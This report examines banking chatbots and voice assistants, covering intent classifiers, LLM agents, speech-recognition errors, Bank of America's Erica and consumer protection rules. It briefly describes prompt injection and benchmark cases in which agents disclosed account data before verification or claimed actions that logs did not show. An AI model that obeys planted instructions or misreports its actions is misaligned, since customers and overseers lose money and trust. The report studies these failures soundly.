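# Chatbots and voice assistants in retail banking: how reliable they are and how far banks in developed and developing markets have got

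## What a bank's conversational assistant consists of and what it may do

A bank's conversational assistant is software that takes customers' requests in ordinary language, either typed (a chatbot) or spoken (a voice assistant or voice bot). Customers use these assistants to check a balance, ask about a fee or report a lost card, and at some banks to send money. In the United States, the ten largest commercial banks all had a chatbot by 2023, and an estimated 37% of the population had used one in 2022, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a review by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance.

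Banks' conversational assistants developed from telephone menus. Banks moved customer service from branches to call centres, then added automated menus to route callers and cut costs. Early chatbots worked in a similar way, offering a fixed list of options or scanning messages for keywords, then returning a preset reply. Later chatbots used an intent classifier, a model that sorts a customer's message into one of a fixed list of requests, such as "check balance" or "make payment". Capital One trained the software behind Eno, its 2017 text-message assistant, on real customer conversations, and Bank of America announced Erica, which picks from approved answers, in 2018. The latest addition is large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce an answer word by word. Wells Fargo said in 2022 that its assistant would use them to process customers' messages, and *Banking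 Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant at Ryt Bank in Malaysia whose LLM prepares payments. Older designs remain in use, and much of the US industry was still running simple rule-based chatbots when the CFPB examined it.

In this report, "developed" markets are countries that the International Monetary Fund classifies as advanced economies, and "developing" markets are those it classifies as emerging and developing economies. The United States, Australia, Sweden and the United Kingdom are in the first group; Malaysia, Brazil and India are in the second. Because the classification applies to countries rather than banks, it cannot be used alone to judge how new a particular bank's technology is.

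### One request, two designs

Take a customer who opens the bank's app and types: "I don't recognise a £60 card payment."

In the classifier design, a model first turns the customer's sentence into a long list of numbers (an embedding), with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings. A second, much smaller model then scores each type of request, or intent, on the bank's list. If "card payment not recognised" gets the top score, the software shows the reply that staff wrote for it, which suggests checking whether the shop trades under another name and shows where to freeze the card or raise a dispute. This design copes with varied wording far better than a keyword search. A rule that looks for "recognise" would miss "An unauthorized payment is in my app", an example in *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024), whereas a classifier can give that message the same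 intent as one containing the keyword. The customer sees only replies the bank has approved, because the software doesn't write its own.

An assistant may give the wrong reply because it has misidentified the customer's request. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced BANKING77, a set of 13,083 customer queries labelled with 77 intents, or kinds of request. Some intents overlap, such as those for an unrecognised card payment, an unrecognised direct debit and an unrecognised cash withdrawal. The best result was 93.7% accuracy with all the training data and 85.2% with ten examples per intent, which is closer to what a bank has when it adds a new kind of request. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) tested 36 models on a subset of the same data. The best embedding-based classifier got 91.6% right,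 while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose LLM working without training examples, got 85.0%.

That comparison favours the classifier, which had the full set of labelled examples to work from. Some of the labels may also be wrong, as *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) acknowledges. Still, it seems fair to expect an error on roughly one message in twelve when a system has a single guess among 77 options. Cost helps to explain why classifiers are still used. Running El Assadi and colleagues' whole benchmark once cost $154 with Gemini and 11 cents with an embedding model of similar overall quality.

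A bank can also have the software ask a clarifying question when it is unsure what the customer wants, such as "Was this a card payment or a direct debit?" *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) takes this approach. It works if two or three intents remain plausible, but one of the paper's examples, about an unrecognised direct debit, has nearly forty candidate intents.

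The agent design handles the same sentence differently. An agent is an LLM that can call software tools to read or change records as well as write replies. A guardrail first checks the message and blocks forbidden requests. According to Chua and colleagues, Ryt Bank uses a version of its own LLM for this check, which labels the message safe or unsafe and gives the category of any breach, such as an attempt to extract the system's instructions. In the next step, retrieval, the system searches the bank's own documents, here the pages on disputed card payments, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input so that the model can base its reply on them rather than on its training data.

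Those documents do not include the customer's transactions. To get them, the model issues a tool call, a structured request to another program, such as a request to list this customer's card payments of £60 in the past month. The program runs the query and returns the result, and the model writes something like "You paid £60 to Northgate Leisure on 3 May. Shall I freeze your card and open a dispute?" If the customer agrees, more tool calls follow. A cautious bank adds a confirmation step before these calls, where the customer sees the details of the action and approves, edits or refuses it, and the bank's ordinary systems then apply their own checks. Another guardrail may compare the reply with the retrieved passages before the customer sees it. When the agent cannot proceed, or when the customer asks, the conversation passes to a member of staff, which is called a handoff.

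All of this gives the model far more to read than a classifier gets, which exposes it to prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants a sentence in a document, tool result or uploaded image, and the model may treat it as an instruction.

It also matters whether a bank writes a rule into the model's instructions or builds it into the tools, so that a forbidden tool call fails. Two tests from the simulation company Veris AI give a rough idea of the difference. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) put eleven voice agents through 3,300 simulated calls to a fictional bank's card line. The instructions forbade any disclosure before the caller had proved their identity, but the tools returned the account data regardless. Agents passed 13 of the 33 calls in which callers tried to find out which of their security answers had been wrong. In a sequel about utility bills, *VAmoS Part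 Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), the tools refused all account access until the caller passed verification, and agents kept to the access rule on 99.0% of calls. The tasks differed, and a call that never reached verification could count as a success, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What speech adds

A voice assistant usually adds two models to the same system. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, the LLM produces a reply, and a speech model reads it aloud. Some newer systems take in and produce sound directly, which can be faster but gives the bank less control over the individual parts.

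Speech recognition tends to go wrong on the words that matter, such as shop names and numbers. For *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, all at the British bank NatWest, recorded 90 people asking about their spending and ran the recordings through eleven recognition set-ups and then an LLM. Even with clean audio, 21.9% of the LLM's tool calls were wrong. The set-ups transcribed the name of one common UK retailer correctly in only 56.3% of 2,703 utterances. They were more accurate on numbers of days, but systematically confused "60" with "sixteen" or "six", so a question about 60 days of spending produced a confident answer for 16 or 6 days. The same error in an amount would have made the assistant search for a £16 payment instead of a £60 one. A garbled shop name often led the model to give no answer, which is annoying, but the customer can at least see that something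 went wrong.

Accent also affected the error rate, more in some models than in others. One set-up had a word error rate of 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else, averaged over quiet and noisy conditions, while others showed hardly any gap. The speakers sat in a quiet room and the researchers added the noise by software, so actual calls may well be messier.

Mistakes in speech output are harder to catch, because a caller who hears the wrong reference number for a £60 dispute cannot tell that it is wrong. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve voice systems on airline, human-resources and IT calls. The spoken errors were concentrated in codes and similar strings, where a system left out a character or replaced one letter with another. They were uncommon, with average scores for spoken accuracy ranging from 0.91 to above 0.99 out of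 1.

Background noise hurts performance more. Across the fourteen systems in the utility-billing test, completion was 38.7% in clean audio and 8.6% with a television on in the caller's room, partly because agents answered the broadcast as if it were the caller. The researchers had picked the tasks for difficulty, and the best system completed 44.7% of calls. *τ-Voice* (2026) found that under realistic noise, accents and interruptions, voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI kept 30–45% of the capability of the best text agents.

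### Four levels of authority

How much an error can cost depends largely on what the bank allows the assistant to do. There are four levels.

1. General answers only. The assistant can explain how to dispute a payment but cannot see that £60 has left the account. One customer who complained to the CFPB described a chatbot of this sort, which gave back the same answers as the company's FAQ page.
2. Reading the account. The assistant finds the £60 payment and names the merchant, but changes nothing. The questions in NatWest's speech test, such as how much the customer spent at Tesco last year, need no more than this.
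3. Acting after the customer confirms. The assistant prepares the card freeze and the dispute, and nothing happens until the customer approves. Ryt Bank's assistant handles payments this way, with a choice of Approve, Decline or Edit.
4. Acting without confirmation. The assistant freezes the card and files the dispute on the strength of the conversation alone. The agents in *VAmoS Bench* had this power, since their tool calls changed card records directly, but that was a simulation with an invented bank.

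A single product can span several levels, because each function has its own level. The technology does not determine the level. U.S. Bank's Smart Assistant, which the CFPB classes as rule-based, could transfer money between accounts and start payments to other people, while a bank may well limit a far more capable LLM to general answers. Published descriptions can conflict. Chua and colleagues write that Eno does not initiate payments, but Capital One's list of Eno's functions, which the CFPB reproduces, includes paying a bill and locking a card. It is unclear from the list whether Eno asks for confirmation first, so those functions could belong to level 3 or level 4.

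### Five ways to fail

The assistant can misunderstand the request. The classifier may wrongly pick "direct debit not recognised", or speech recognition may turn "sixty" into "sixteen", and the assistant then gives a good answer to a different question. The CFPB describes a related problem in which the assistant recognises a dispute only if the customer uses particular words or phrasings. A customer who writes "what's this £60?" might then never start the dispute process that the law entitles them to.

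The assistant may also make a false statement. If nothing in its sources supports the statement, it is a hallucination. An example is "you will have the £60 back within 48 hours" when the bank's terms include no such promise. False statements can also concern the assistant's own actions. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer and colleagues counted at least 27 cases, among 1,290 failed checks, where an agent's words did not match the record. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending card replacement, but the log contained no cancellation.

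A wrong action changes something, as when the assistant disputes a different £60 payment or cancels the customer's other card. Only assistants at levels 3 and 4 can do this, and at level 3 the customer has a chance to notice the mistake before it happens.

An omitted step is harder to notice because the outcome may look right. Suppose the bank's policy requires the assistant to offer a freeze before it orders a replacement card. The customer asks for a new card and gets one, but whoever spent the £60 can keep using the old one. *VAmoS Bench* included this rule, and agents passed 1 call in 33 when callers demanded a replacement without the freeze. A confirmation screen helps little because the customer has no particular reason to know what is missing from it.

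Finally, the customer may be unable to reach a person. The CFPB describes customers caught in a "doom loop", in which the chatbot can't handle their problem and keeps repeating itself. One customer wrote that a virtual assistant had sent them in circles on the day their card payment was due, and that they now expected a late fee. Complaints like this show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. If the customer with the £60 payment can't reach a person, there is also nobody to correct any of the other four failures.

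An agent that gets a request right once may not do so the next time. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each task five times. For the median system, the share of tasks passed at least once was 44 percentage points higher than the pass^5 score, which is the chance of passing all five attempts.

### Containment rate

The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without a handoff, so customers who gave up count the same as those who got the right answer. Companies proudly announce rates of 70, 80 or even 90%, according to *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics*, a page from the software vendor Calabrio.

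Suppose 100 customers start a chat about a payment they don't recognise, and 80 of the chats end without a handoff to staff, giving a containment rate of 80%. If 25 of those 80 customers later ring the bank about the same payment, the chatbot solved the problem for at most 55 customers, and probably fewer, because some will have given up or believed a wrong answer. Staff dealt with 45 customers, not just the 20 who were handed over. Some of those 20 handoffs may have been the best possible outcome, for instance where the payment turned out to be the first sign of a larger fraud.

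The containment rate also makes a bad target, because a bank could raise it to 100% by removing the option to speak to a person. *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Call Centre Helper, compares it to average handle time, an older target that led call-centre staff to rush customers off the phone. The piece offers no measurements.

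Asking customers whether they got what they wanted does not solve the problem either. In Meyer and colleagues' utility-billing test, the simulated callers judged that they had met their goal on 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those calls (54.2%) had failed. The callers were software and the tasks were deliberately hard, so that percentage will not carry over to a real bank. Real customers would probably make the same mistake, though, because a caller who hears "your payment is recorded" cannot see whether any tool recorded the right amount.

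## Bank of America's Erica: approved answers at large scale

Erica, the assistant in Bank of America's mobile app, uses the classifier design at very large scale. The bank launched it in June 2018. The bank says that by October 2026 Erica had 24.2 million users and had handled 3.8 billion interactions, with nearly 200 million more every quarter.

Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) reports nearly 50 million Erica users since launch, including people who tried it once and never came back. The bank's *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026) reports 20.6 million users for 2025 alone. That is about a third of the 60 million clients who use the bank's digital services.

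Erica began as a way to find features in Bank of America's app. Customers kept phoning to order a chequebook or ask about a transaction because the app's features for doing so were three menus deep on a small screen. The bank first tried putting Google search inside the app. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, recalls in American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'* (2026) that "What's my balance?" could bring up a picture of a scale or a yoga class.

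### What Erica can do with an account

Most requests to Erica are for small tasks. *B of A's Erica Surpasses 2 Billion Interactions* (2024) lists the most common as finding an account or routing number (1.7 million requests a month) and finding a transaction (1.5 million). Another 900,000 a month are for help with transfers and bill payments. Erica also forecasts whether a balance will rise or fall over the next seven days and points out unusual charges. Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's technology chief, learned from it that a gym had charged him three times for his son's membership. All these tasks except transfers and bill payments need only level 2 authority, which is permission to read the account.

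Payments are at level 3. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, which draws on interviews with seven of the bank's executives, describes one. A customer types that they want to send Jorge $20 from their checking account for last week's lunch. The software treats this as a payment through Zelle, a US service for sending money between people's bank accounts. It looks up Jorge in the customer's contacts, fills in the amount, writes "Lunch last week" in the memo field and shows the details for the customer to confirm. A customer who reads these details can stop the payment if the software has picked the wrong Jorge.

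Customers also often ask Erica about locking or replacing a card, though it is unclear whether Erica does this itself or takes them to the right page of the app. Erica cannot cancel a subscription, but it gives customers the merchant's details so they can call to cancel.

Level 4 is some way off. In Banking Transformed's 2026 podcast *What 3.2 Billion AI Conversations Taught Bank of America*, Jorge Camargo, the bank's head of digital platforms, said it would be five years or more before customers welcomed AI that moves money for them. He also said voice accounts for only 2% of Erica's interactions, so the speech-recognition errors in NatWest's test matter little here for now.

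### Matching a request to an approved answer

At Bank of America, an "intent" is a type of request paired with its approved answer or workflow. Erica has about 700 intents and draws on 110 of the bank's systems. Camargo said the bank's billions of conversations had shown that about 700 topics cover nearly everything in consumer banking. That may be true, but a system that sorts every message into one of those topics is not well suited to finding new ones.

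A customer who types a question gets a list of common questions and picks the closest. If none fits, Erica suggests related topics or offers contact with staff by live chat, phone or appointment. The list makes Erica more reliable. On BANKING77, good classifiers got roughly one message in twelve wrong when they had a single guess among 77 intents. Erica has nine times as many intents, but the customer can choose the right question if it appears anywhere on the list.

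No LLM was writing Erica's replies in June 2026. Moynihan told American Banker that the bank constrains Erica so that it gives the right answers, and that free-form agentic AI would replace it someday. He also called Erica a "small language model", which could mislead readers into thinking that it writes its own replies, but a language model can classify text without writing any. *Inside Bank of America's 'build once' AI strategy* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that the early platform used open-source language tools such as BERT and that engineers can swap in new models. The bank built a second version in 2025 with generative models in mind, and Donoghue (2026) reported in April that it planned to put agentic AI into more of its client-facing platforms. So the switch to agentic AI may well come, but the October 2026 fact sheet does not mention generative replies, and Erica was probably still answering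 from approved text in late 2026.

This design nearly eliminates invented statements, one of the five failures. Erica cannot promise a refund within 48 hours unless one person at the bank wrote that promise and another approved it. Gopalkrishnan argued against LLMs on these grounds, telling American Banker that even if the best models avoid hallucination 98% of the time, a bank cannot be wrong in 2% of what it tells customers. He also thought an LLM would be expensive overkill for short messages that mostly need routing to the right place. Steven Ramirez, a consultant, added that the bank can validate such a system and expect the same answer to the same question each time. By contrast, the voice agents in *EVA-Bench* often passed a task once and then failed it on another attempt.

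But Gopalkrishnan's comparison is a little unfair to LLMs, because a classifier also makes mistakes, though of a different kind. It can choose an approved answer that is accurate but doesn't apply to the customer, such as the time limit for disputing a credit card payment when they asked about a debit card. Approved text can also go out of date, which is one reason the bank's data scientists had made some 85,000 changes to Erica by 2026, from fixing typos to adding large features. When the answer is a number from the customer's own account, its accuracy depends on the bank's records. Moynihan gave the example of a customer with five accounts asking about one cheque out of twenty that month.

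Ramirez conceded that an LLM can make inferences about unfamiliar situations better than a more rigid model can. When wildfires hit Los Angeles in 2025, the bank already had a help programme for customers affected by disasters, and approved text describing it. Staff still had to train Erica to connect messages about Los Angeles or wildfires with that programme. They did so quickly, as Camargo told Banking Transformed, but until then a customer who had lost a house might have had to use particular words to find the help.

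A bank can also use an LLM to interpret a customer's message and still reply with approved text. Gopalkrishnan told Tearsheet, a financial technology publication, that generative AI could considerably improve Erica's classification. Wells Fargo seems to have moved in this direction earlier, when it planned in 2022 to have LLMs process messages sent to its assistant, Fargo. An LLM can process a message without writing the answer, which may explain why American Banker still reported in early 2026 that US banks were not offering LLM-based assistants to customers.

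Capital One's Eno predates today's LLMs, but it can still act on a customer's account. Its listed functions include paying a bill, which gives it authority similar to Erica's. With both assistants, the harm a misread message can do depends more on the confirmation step than on the model that interprets the message.

### What counts as an interaction

Most of Erica's billions of interactions are unprompted messages rather than answers to customers' questions. When the total passed 2 billion in April 2024, Bank of America reported 800 million responses to customers' inquiries and 1.2 billion "personalized insights and guidance". An insight is a message that Erica offers unprompted, for example that a subscription has gone up in price or a refund has arrived. The proportions had hardly changed by 2026, when Camargo put customers' own questions at 35–40% of the total and unprompted messages at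 60% and growing.

In 2025, Erica's 20.6 million users had nearly 700 million interactions with it, or about 34 each. If 35–40% of those were questions, the average user asked it a question about once a month.

The total excludes the bank's ordinary alerts, which Bank of America reports separately and which numbered 13.3 billion in 2025. It is less clear what a customer has to do for an insight to count. Bank of America wrote in 2025 that clients had "received and interacted with" 1.7 billion insights. American Banker describes the same 60% as visits to Erica's home page, where the insights appear. On that reading, a customer who opens the page and glances at a note about their spending has had an interaction.

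The insights can still be useful. Gopalkrishnan thought that without one he would not have noticed the gym's charges until the end of the month. But Erica sends insights without being asked, so there is no request to misunderstand, and a count that is mostly insights is poor evidence of how well it answers questions.

The bank's one published figure on quality is that more than 98% of users find the information they need. The bank doesn't say how it measured this. The figure could come from a survey, or from counting conversations that ended without a handoff, in which case it would be a containment rate. It is also a percentage of users, not requests, so someone who found a routing number in March but got no help with a dispute in June might count as a success. Even if the figure is accurate, up to about 480,000 of the current 24.2 million users did not find what they needed.

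CashPro Chat, Bank of America's version of Erica for corporate clients, has a containment rate of about 43%, an executive told American Banker. Corporate requests are probably harder than requests for a routing number, so this need not conflict with the 98% figure. But the two figures aren't directly comparable because they count different things.

Bank of America does not report in its milestone releases how often Erica gives a wrong answer, how many requests stay unresolved, or how many customers later phone about the same issue. The figure for follow-up calls would be the most useful, and the bank evidently can measure something like it, since it reports that the employee version of Erica has cut calls to the internal help desk by 55%. For customers, it says only that Erica has decreased call-centre volume "significantly". Even the 55% may slightly overstate the software's effect. The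 bank adapted Erica for employees during the pandemic, when staff new to working from home were making large numbers of calls to the help desk about video calls, and some of those requests for help would have stopped anyway.

### Generative AI for staff first

Bank of America does use generative AI in customer service, but to assist employees who deal with the customer themselves. EricaAssist, a tool for call-centre representatives, summarises why a client is calling, gathers relevant information and recommends next steps during the call. Bank of America (2026) announced new generative features for the tool in July and said that more than 18,000 representatives were using it, that guidance arrived in under three seconds and that calls had become nearly a minute shorter on average.

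The one-minute saving is hard to interpret because the bank gave no starting call length and no comparison group. The bank announced the saving together with new features, but its call centres already had an earlier version of EricaAssist, so some or all of the saving may come from that version. A shorter call is also not necessarily a better one, and the release has no figures for how many callers got their problem solved or how often representatives rejected the tool's advice.

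Other banks have made the same choice about where to use generative AI. In a 2024 survey reported in American Banker's *Bank of America*, only 23% of the banks that had deployed it were using it to communicate directly with customers. The obvious reason is that an employee can catch a mistake. If the model writes that a customer has 90 days to dispute a payment when the bank's rule is 60, a representative who handles disputes all week has a fair chance of noticing. The customer would almost certainly not notice and might miss the deadline. The employee also remains responsible for what the caller is told.

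Staff also have more work that suits an LLM, because they have to get through long documents, while customers mostly want a short, exact answer. At Merrill, the bank's wealth management business, the procedure for handling a dead client's account is a six-page PowerPoint. The bank has been testing a model that uses it to answer employees' questions, with a person reviewing and approving the content. Aaron McPherson, a consultant, told American Banker that employees will use generative AI whatever the bank decides, so it may as well provide a version that its IT department can monitor.

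Starting with staff lets a bank find out how a model goes wrong before customers depend on it. *Bank of America’s Hari Gopalkrishnan on AI, Innovation, and the Customer Experience*, from the US securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, mentions two of the bank's checks, a second LLM that judges the first one's output and human review of a sample.

However, the protection an employee provides depends on the job. An adviser preparing for tomorrow's meeting has time to open the source document, but a representative who gets a suggestion within three seconds, with a caller on the line, has much less. The representative may also have little reason to doubt a tool that has been right all morning. If the bank also judges representatives by the length of their calls, checking suggestions is the first step they will drop.

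## The US consumer bureau's inquiry and what customers have reported since

Bank of America publishes usage figures for Erica but not the share of questions it fails to answer. The first official account of such failures is the CFPB's June 2023 review of chatbots in banking. The bureau looked at what the ten largest commercial banks offered, read outside studies and drew on complaints it had received from customers. It concluded that chatbots can handle basic questions but become less useful as problems get more complex, and that some customers with a dispute could not reach anyone able to resolve it.

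The review took its estimate that 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022 from a December 2022 article about Erica by the research firm Insider Intelligence, which put the number of users at 98 million and expected 110.9 million by 2026. Sweet (2023), in *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog*, reported the estimate for the Associated Press as the bureau's, although it was not the bureau's own.

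### Customers who could not reach anyone

One customer used a company's chat service to dispute a transaction. The chat agent promised to open a dispute and said a conditional credit would arrive within 48 hours. The following Tuesday there was no credit and no sign of the dispute. A second agent confirmed that the first had never opened one and made the same promise, but could not give a case number. After another 48 hours nothing had changed, and the customer was talking to a third agent.

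Someone else received a collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe. The phone menus asked for account details, and the online chat kept telling them to log in, which they couldn't do without an account. A third person wrote that their bank's mobile chatbot never got past asking which account they were calling about.

Rohit Chopra, then the bureau's director, told Sweet that his staff had repeatedly come across complaints about loops like these. But the agents in the first complaint may have been people, since the customer never calls them bots. The bureau notes that staff who have to follow a rigid script can also fail to recognise a dispute.

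The bureau did not publish a count of chatbot complaints to compare with the 98 million users. The complaints it quotes date from June 2020 to January 2023, so they mostly or entirely concern older designs. The bureau based its warnings about LLMs on tests of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, not on tests of chatbots that banks offered to customers.

Sweet's report quotes no bank in reply, but the bureau itself summarises the case for chatbots, which is that they answer immediately, at any hour, and cost less than staff. The review puts the saving at $8 billion a year, or about $0.70 per interaction, but takes that figure from a 2017 Juniper Research forecast. The bureau counters that an immediate reply is not much use if it only points to a long policy document. It also doubts that competition will fix the problem, because customers usually discover that they can't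 reach a person only after something has gone wrong, and mortgage borrowers do not choose the company that services their loan.

The review also covers the risk that attackers will steal chat logs, which contain the personal details customers type to prove who they are. Many banks buy their chatbots from suppliers, which gives attackers another way in. The bureau cites a 2018 case from outside banking, in which attackers planted code on the servers of the company that supplied Ticketmaster UK's chatbot. The breach affected 9.4 million people and exposed 60,000 payment cards.

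### When a chat message becomes a legal notice

A chatbot that fails to recognise a dispute can put the bank in breach of Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers. The rule covers debit card payments, cash withdrawals and transfers between accounts, and gives customers the right to have the bank investigate errors, including payments they did not authorise. A customer might report such a payment by typing "I didn't make this $60 debit card payment" into the chatbot in the bank's app.

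1. **The customer asserts an error.** According to the official commentary on the rule, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, a customer who only asks whether a payment has gone through has not asserted one. "I didn't make this payment" clearly does. "What's this $60?" is harder to place, but it may well count as a request for clarification, which the rule also treats as an error and which the bank can satisfy by giving the information.
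2. **The bank receives notice.** The customer doesn't have to give an account number if the bank can identify the account another way, and in the bank's own app it normally can. The bank may insist that customers report errors only to a particular phone number or address. But it must then have reasonable procedures for referring customers who try another route.
3. **The investigation starts promptly.** Sonbuchner (2025), in *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, lists conditions that banks may not impose first, such as a visit to a branch, a police report or an attempt to settle the matter with the shop. Sonbuchner is a senior examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.
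4. **The bank has ten business days**, or 20 for a new account. If it needs longer, it must generally credit the customer with the disputed amount in the meantime, including any interest.
5. **The bank decides.** It has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and if it can't, it must credit the account. It has one business day to correct an error once it has found one, and three to report the result. If it rejects the claim, it must explain why in writing and tell the customer about their right to see the documents it relied on.

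The second step matters most for chatbots. A bank doesn't have to accept disputes by chat. A chatbot that replies "To report a payment you didn't make, call this number" probably meets the requirement if someone answers the phone, but one that returns a page of frequently asked questions probably doesn't. A message to a chatbot may be a valid notice, but none of these documents settles the question. Neither the commentary nor Sonbuchner mentions chatbots, and the CFPB wrote that its review was not an interpretation of any regulation.

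If the chatbot misses the message, the bank has no open case, so the ten days can pass without an investigation or a temporary credit. The customer may not realise this, especially if the chatbot's reply sounded helpful. The rule also gives customers only 60 days to report an error, starting when the bank sends the first statement showing it. A customer who is waiting for an answer could miss that deadline.

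Delay can also increase the customer's losses. In an example from Sonbuchner, a customer loses a debit card on 1 January and notices the same day, but does not tell the bank until 30 April. Someone else spends $400 on the card on 2 January, $600 on 6 January and $800 on 10 April. On 5 February, the bank sends a statement showing both January payments. The customer has to bear $1,300 of the $1,800. That consists of $500 for January, because the customer took more than two business days to report the loss, and the full $800 for April, because that payment came more than 60 days after the statement.

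The same customer might instead have written "I've lost my card and someone has spent $400" to the bank's chatbot on 3 January and received only its opening hours in reply. The customer should be liable for only $50 if that message counts as notice, but still for $1,300 if the bank treats the April call as the first report. The $1,250 difference would depend on a chat log that the bank holds, so the customer would be wise to take a screenshot of the chat.

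Sonbuchner advises banks to check that disputes reach the right staff from every channel, including tellers, receptionists and the email inbox for customer feedback. Chatbots belong on that list too, since they probably receive more messages than the inbox.

### What has changed since 2025

The CFPB's review was still on its website in July 2026, with no notice of withdrawal, but that doesn't show whether the bureau is still pursuing the issue. The review never created any obligations for banks, but Regulation E does. Sonbuchner's October 2025 article describes violations of the regulation that Federal Reserve examiners had found, including delayed investigations and failures to give temporary credit.

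California has meanwhile passed a law aimed at these loops. From 1 January 2027, businesses with more than $500 million in revenue will have 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person or book a call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Fines can reach $5,000 per violation. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports that the law requires only a good-faith effort and that companies must also tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot.

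Business groups had objected to an earlier draft. In a coalition letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) complained that the bill covered even free services and seemed to protect a Californian temporarily studying in New York. That draft also limited total hold time to ten minutes. It is unclear whether the final law covers banks, and the letter does not necessarily represent the banks' own position.

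### Satisfied users, except when something goes wrong

Surveys are a better guide than complaints to what ordinary customers think. The market research company JD Power questioned 18,028 bank and credit card customers between January and March 2026. *AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Struggle with Complex Tasks* (2026) reports that 28% of national banks' and card companies' app customers used an assistant. Their overall satisfaction with the app averaged 736 on a 1,000-point scale, 18 points higher than among customers who did not use one. That gap is sizeable for this survey, in which only three points separate the top three national banks' apps.

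The gap in satisfaction between users and non-users does not show that assistants make customers happier. JD Power also found that assistant users tend to be younger, more comfortable with technology and heavier users of the app. They might well give the app a higher score even without an assistant. Customers who stopped using the assistant because they hated it may now count as non-users, which would also widen the gap. And a bank that builds a good assistant has probably built a good app around it. To test whether the assistant itself raises satisfaction, a bank could give it to a random half of its customers and compare everyone in the two halves, whether or not they used it.

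Satisfaction with the assistants drops sharply when customers use them to solve a problem, dispute a charge or identify fraud. Jennifer White, who runs JD Power's financial services research, blamed limited ways of reaching staff, which leave customers in self-service loops. The CFPB described much the same problem three years earlier, but its evidence came from people who had chosen to complain, whereas this finding comes from a survey.

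But JD Power's release gives no figure for the drop, and part of it may have little to do with the software. A customer who has just lost $600 to a thief is likely to be unhappy whether a chatbot or a person answers. The most useful comparison would be with customers who took the same problem to a person by phone.

Consumer Reports, a non-profit consumer organisation, found more mixed opinions. For its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), the research organisation NORC interviewed a nationally representative sample of 4,073 adults in September and October 2025, in English and Spanish, online and by phone. The survey covered insurers and lenders as well as banks. Of those surveyed, 46% said they had come across a financial company's customer service chatbot. Of these, 36% felt generally positive about the experience, 42% felt negative and 22% had no opinion.

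The report's closing summary overstates the case when it says that most people who knowingly encounter AI in financial services have negative experiences. For chatbots, negative experiences outnumbered positive ones by six percentage points but were not a majority. About 1,900 people answered that question, so the gap is only slightly larger than sampling error could produce. Chatbots still did much worse than fraud alerts, which 70% of the people who had encountered AI in them viewed positively. But the chatbot result was far less negative than that of a survey the CFPB cited in 2023, in which 80% of chatbot users came away more frustrated.

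People were more cautious about giving a chatbot access to their accounts. Only 35% said they would be comfortable letting one go into their account and fix a billing problem, and most of those were "somewhat" rather than "very" comfortable. A similar share, 32%, would be comfortable with an AI agent with level 4 authority that moved money between their own accounts to avoid a fee without asking each time. Asked what would make them more comfortable with agents, 47% chose being able to speak to a person at any time to stop the agent, and 45% chose approving each action before it happens.

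These answers are mostly about something people have not tried. Only 1% said they had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without fixed rules, and most of the examples they gave were ordinary automation, such as overdraft protection. Opinions could shift a good deal in either direction once people have used such a service.

### The benchmark on disabled, immigrant and older customers

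An average can hide poor results for some customers. The CFPB warned that chatbots may fail more often for people with limited English, and Sweet's report raises the same concern about older customers, but neither gives failure rates. In March 2026 a benchmark appeared to provide some. *Bank AI chatbots are failing disabled, immigrant and older users* (2026), an article from the British news site The Canary, reported that eight of nine institutions scored "Severe" or "Critical", and that 82.7% of conversations with vulnerable users ended in severe or critical failure.

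The results were at least four months old by then, because Carla Canino had announced the 82.7% figure in a newsletter the previous November. Canino founded Kindlee, the start-up that produced the results, which sells audits of financial chatbots. *Kindness and Code* (Kindlee, 2025) also invited financial institutions to join Kindlee's benchmarking programme and advertised for a partner to try its product. The Canary calls the study independent, and it is independent of the institutions it tested, but Kindlee has an obvious interest in finding that they need help.

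Some details changed between the two accounts. Both give an average risk score of 7.7 out of 10, but Kindlee called this "Critical" in November, while The Canary's version has it as "Severe". The index's abbreviation, KCTI, stood for "Kindlee Cost of Trust Index" in the newsletter and "Kindlee Conversational Trust Index" by March. The promised return on fixing the problems went from 484% over 18 months to 1,578% over three years. The published bands are also applied loosely, as Western Union is labelled "Critical" with a score of 8.45 even though that band starts at 8.5.

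The test consisted of only 98 conversations with nine institutions, using six invented customers. That is fewer than two conversations on average for each customer at each institution, so a single odd reply could noticeably change an institution's score. Only three of the nine (HSBC, Santander and Belfius) are conventional banks. The others are insurers, payment companies and Brex, which serves businesses.

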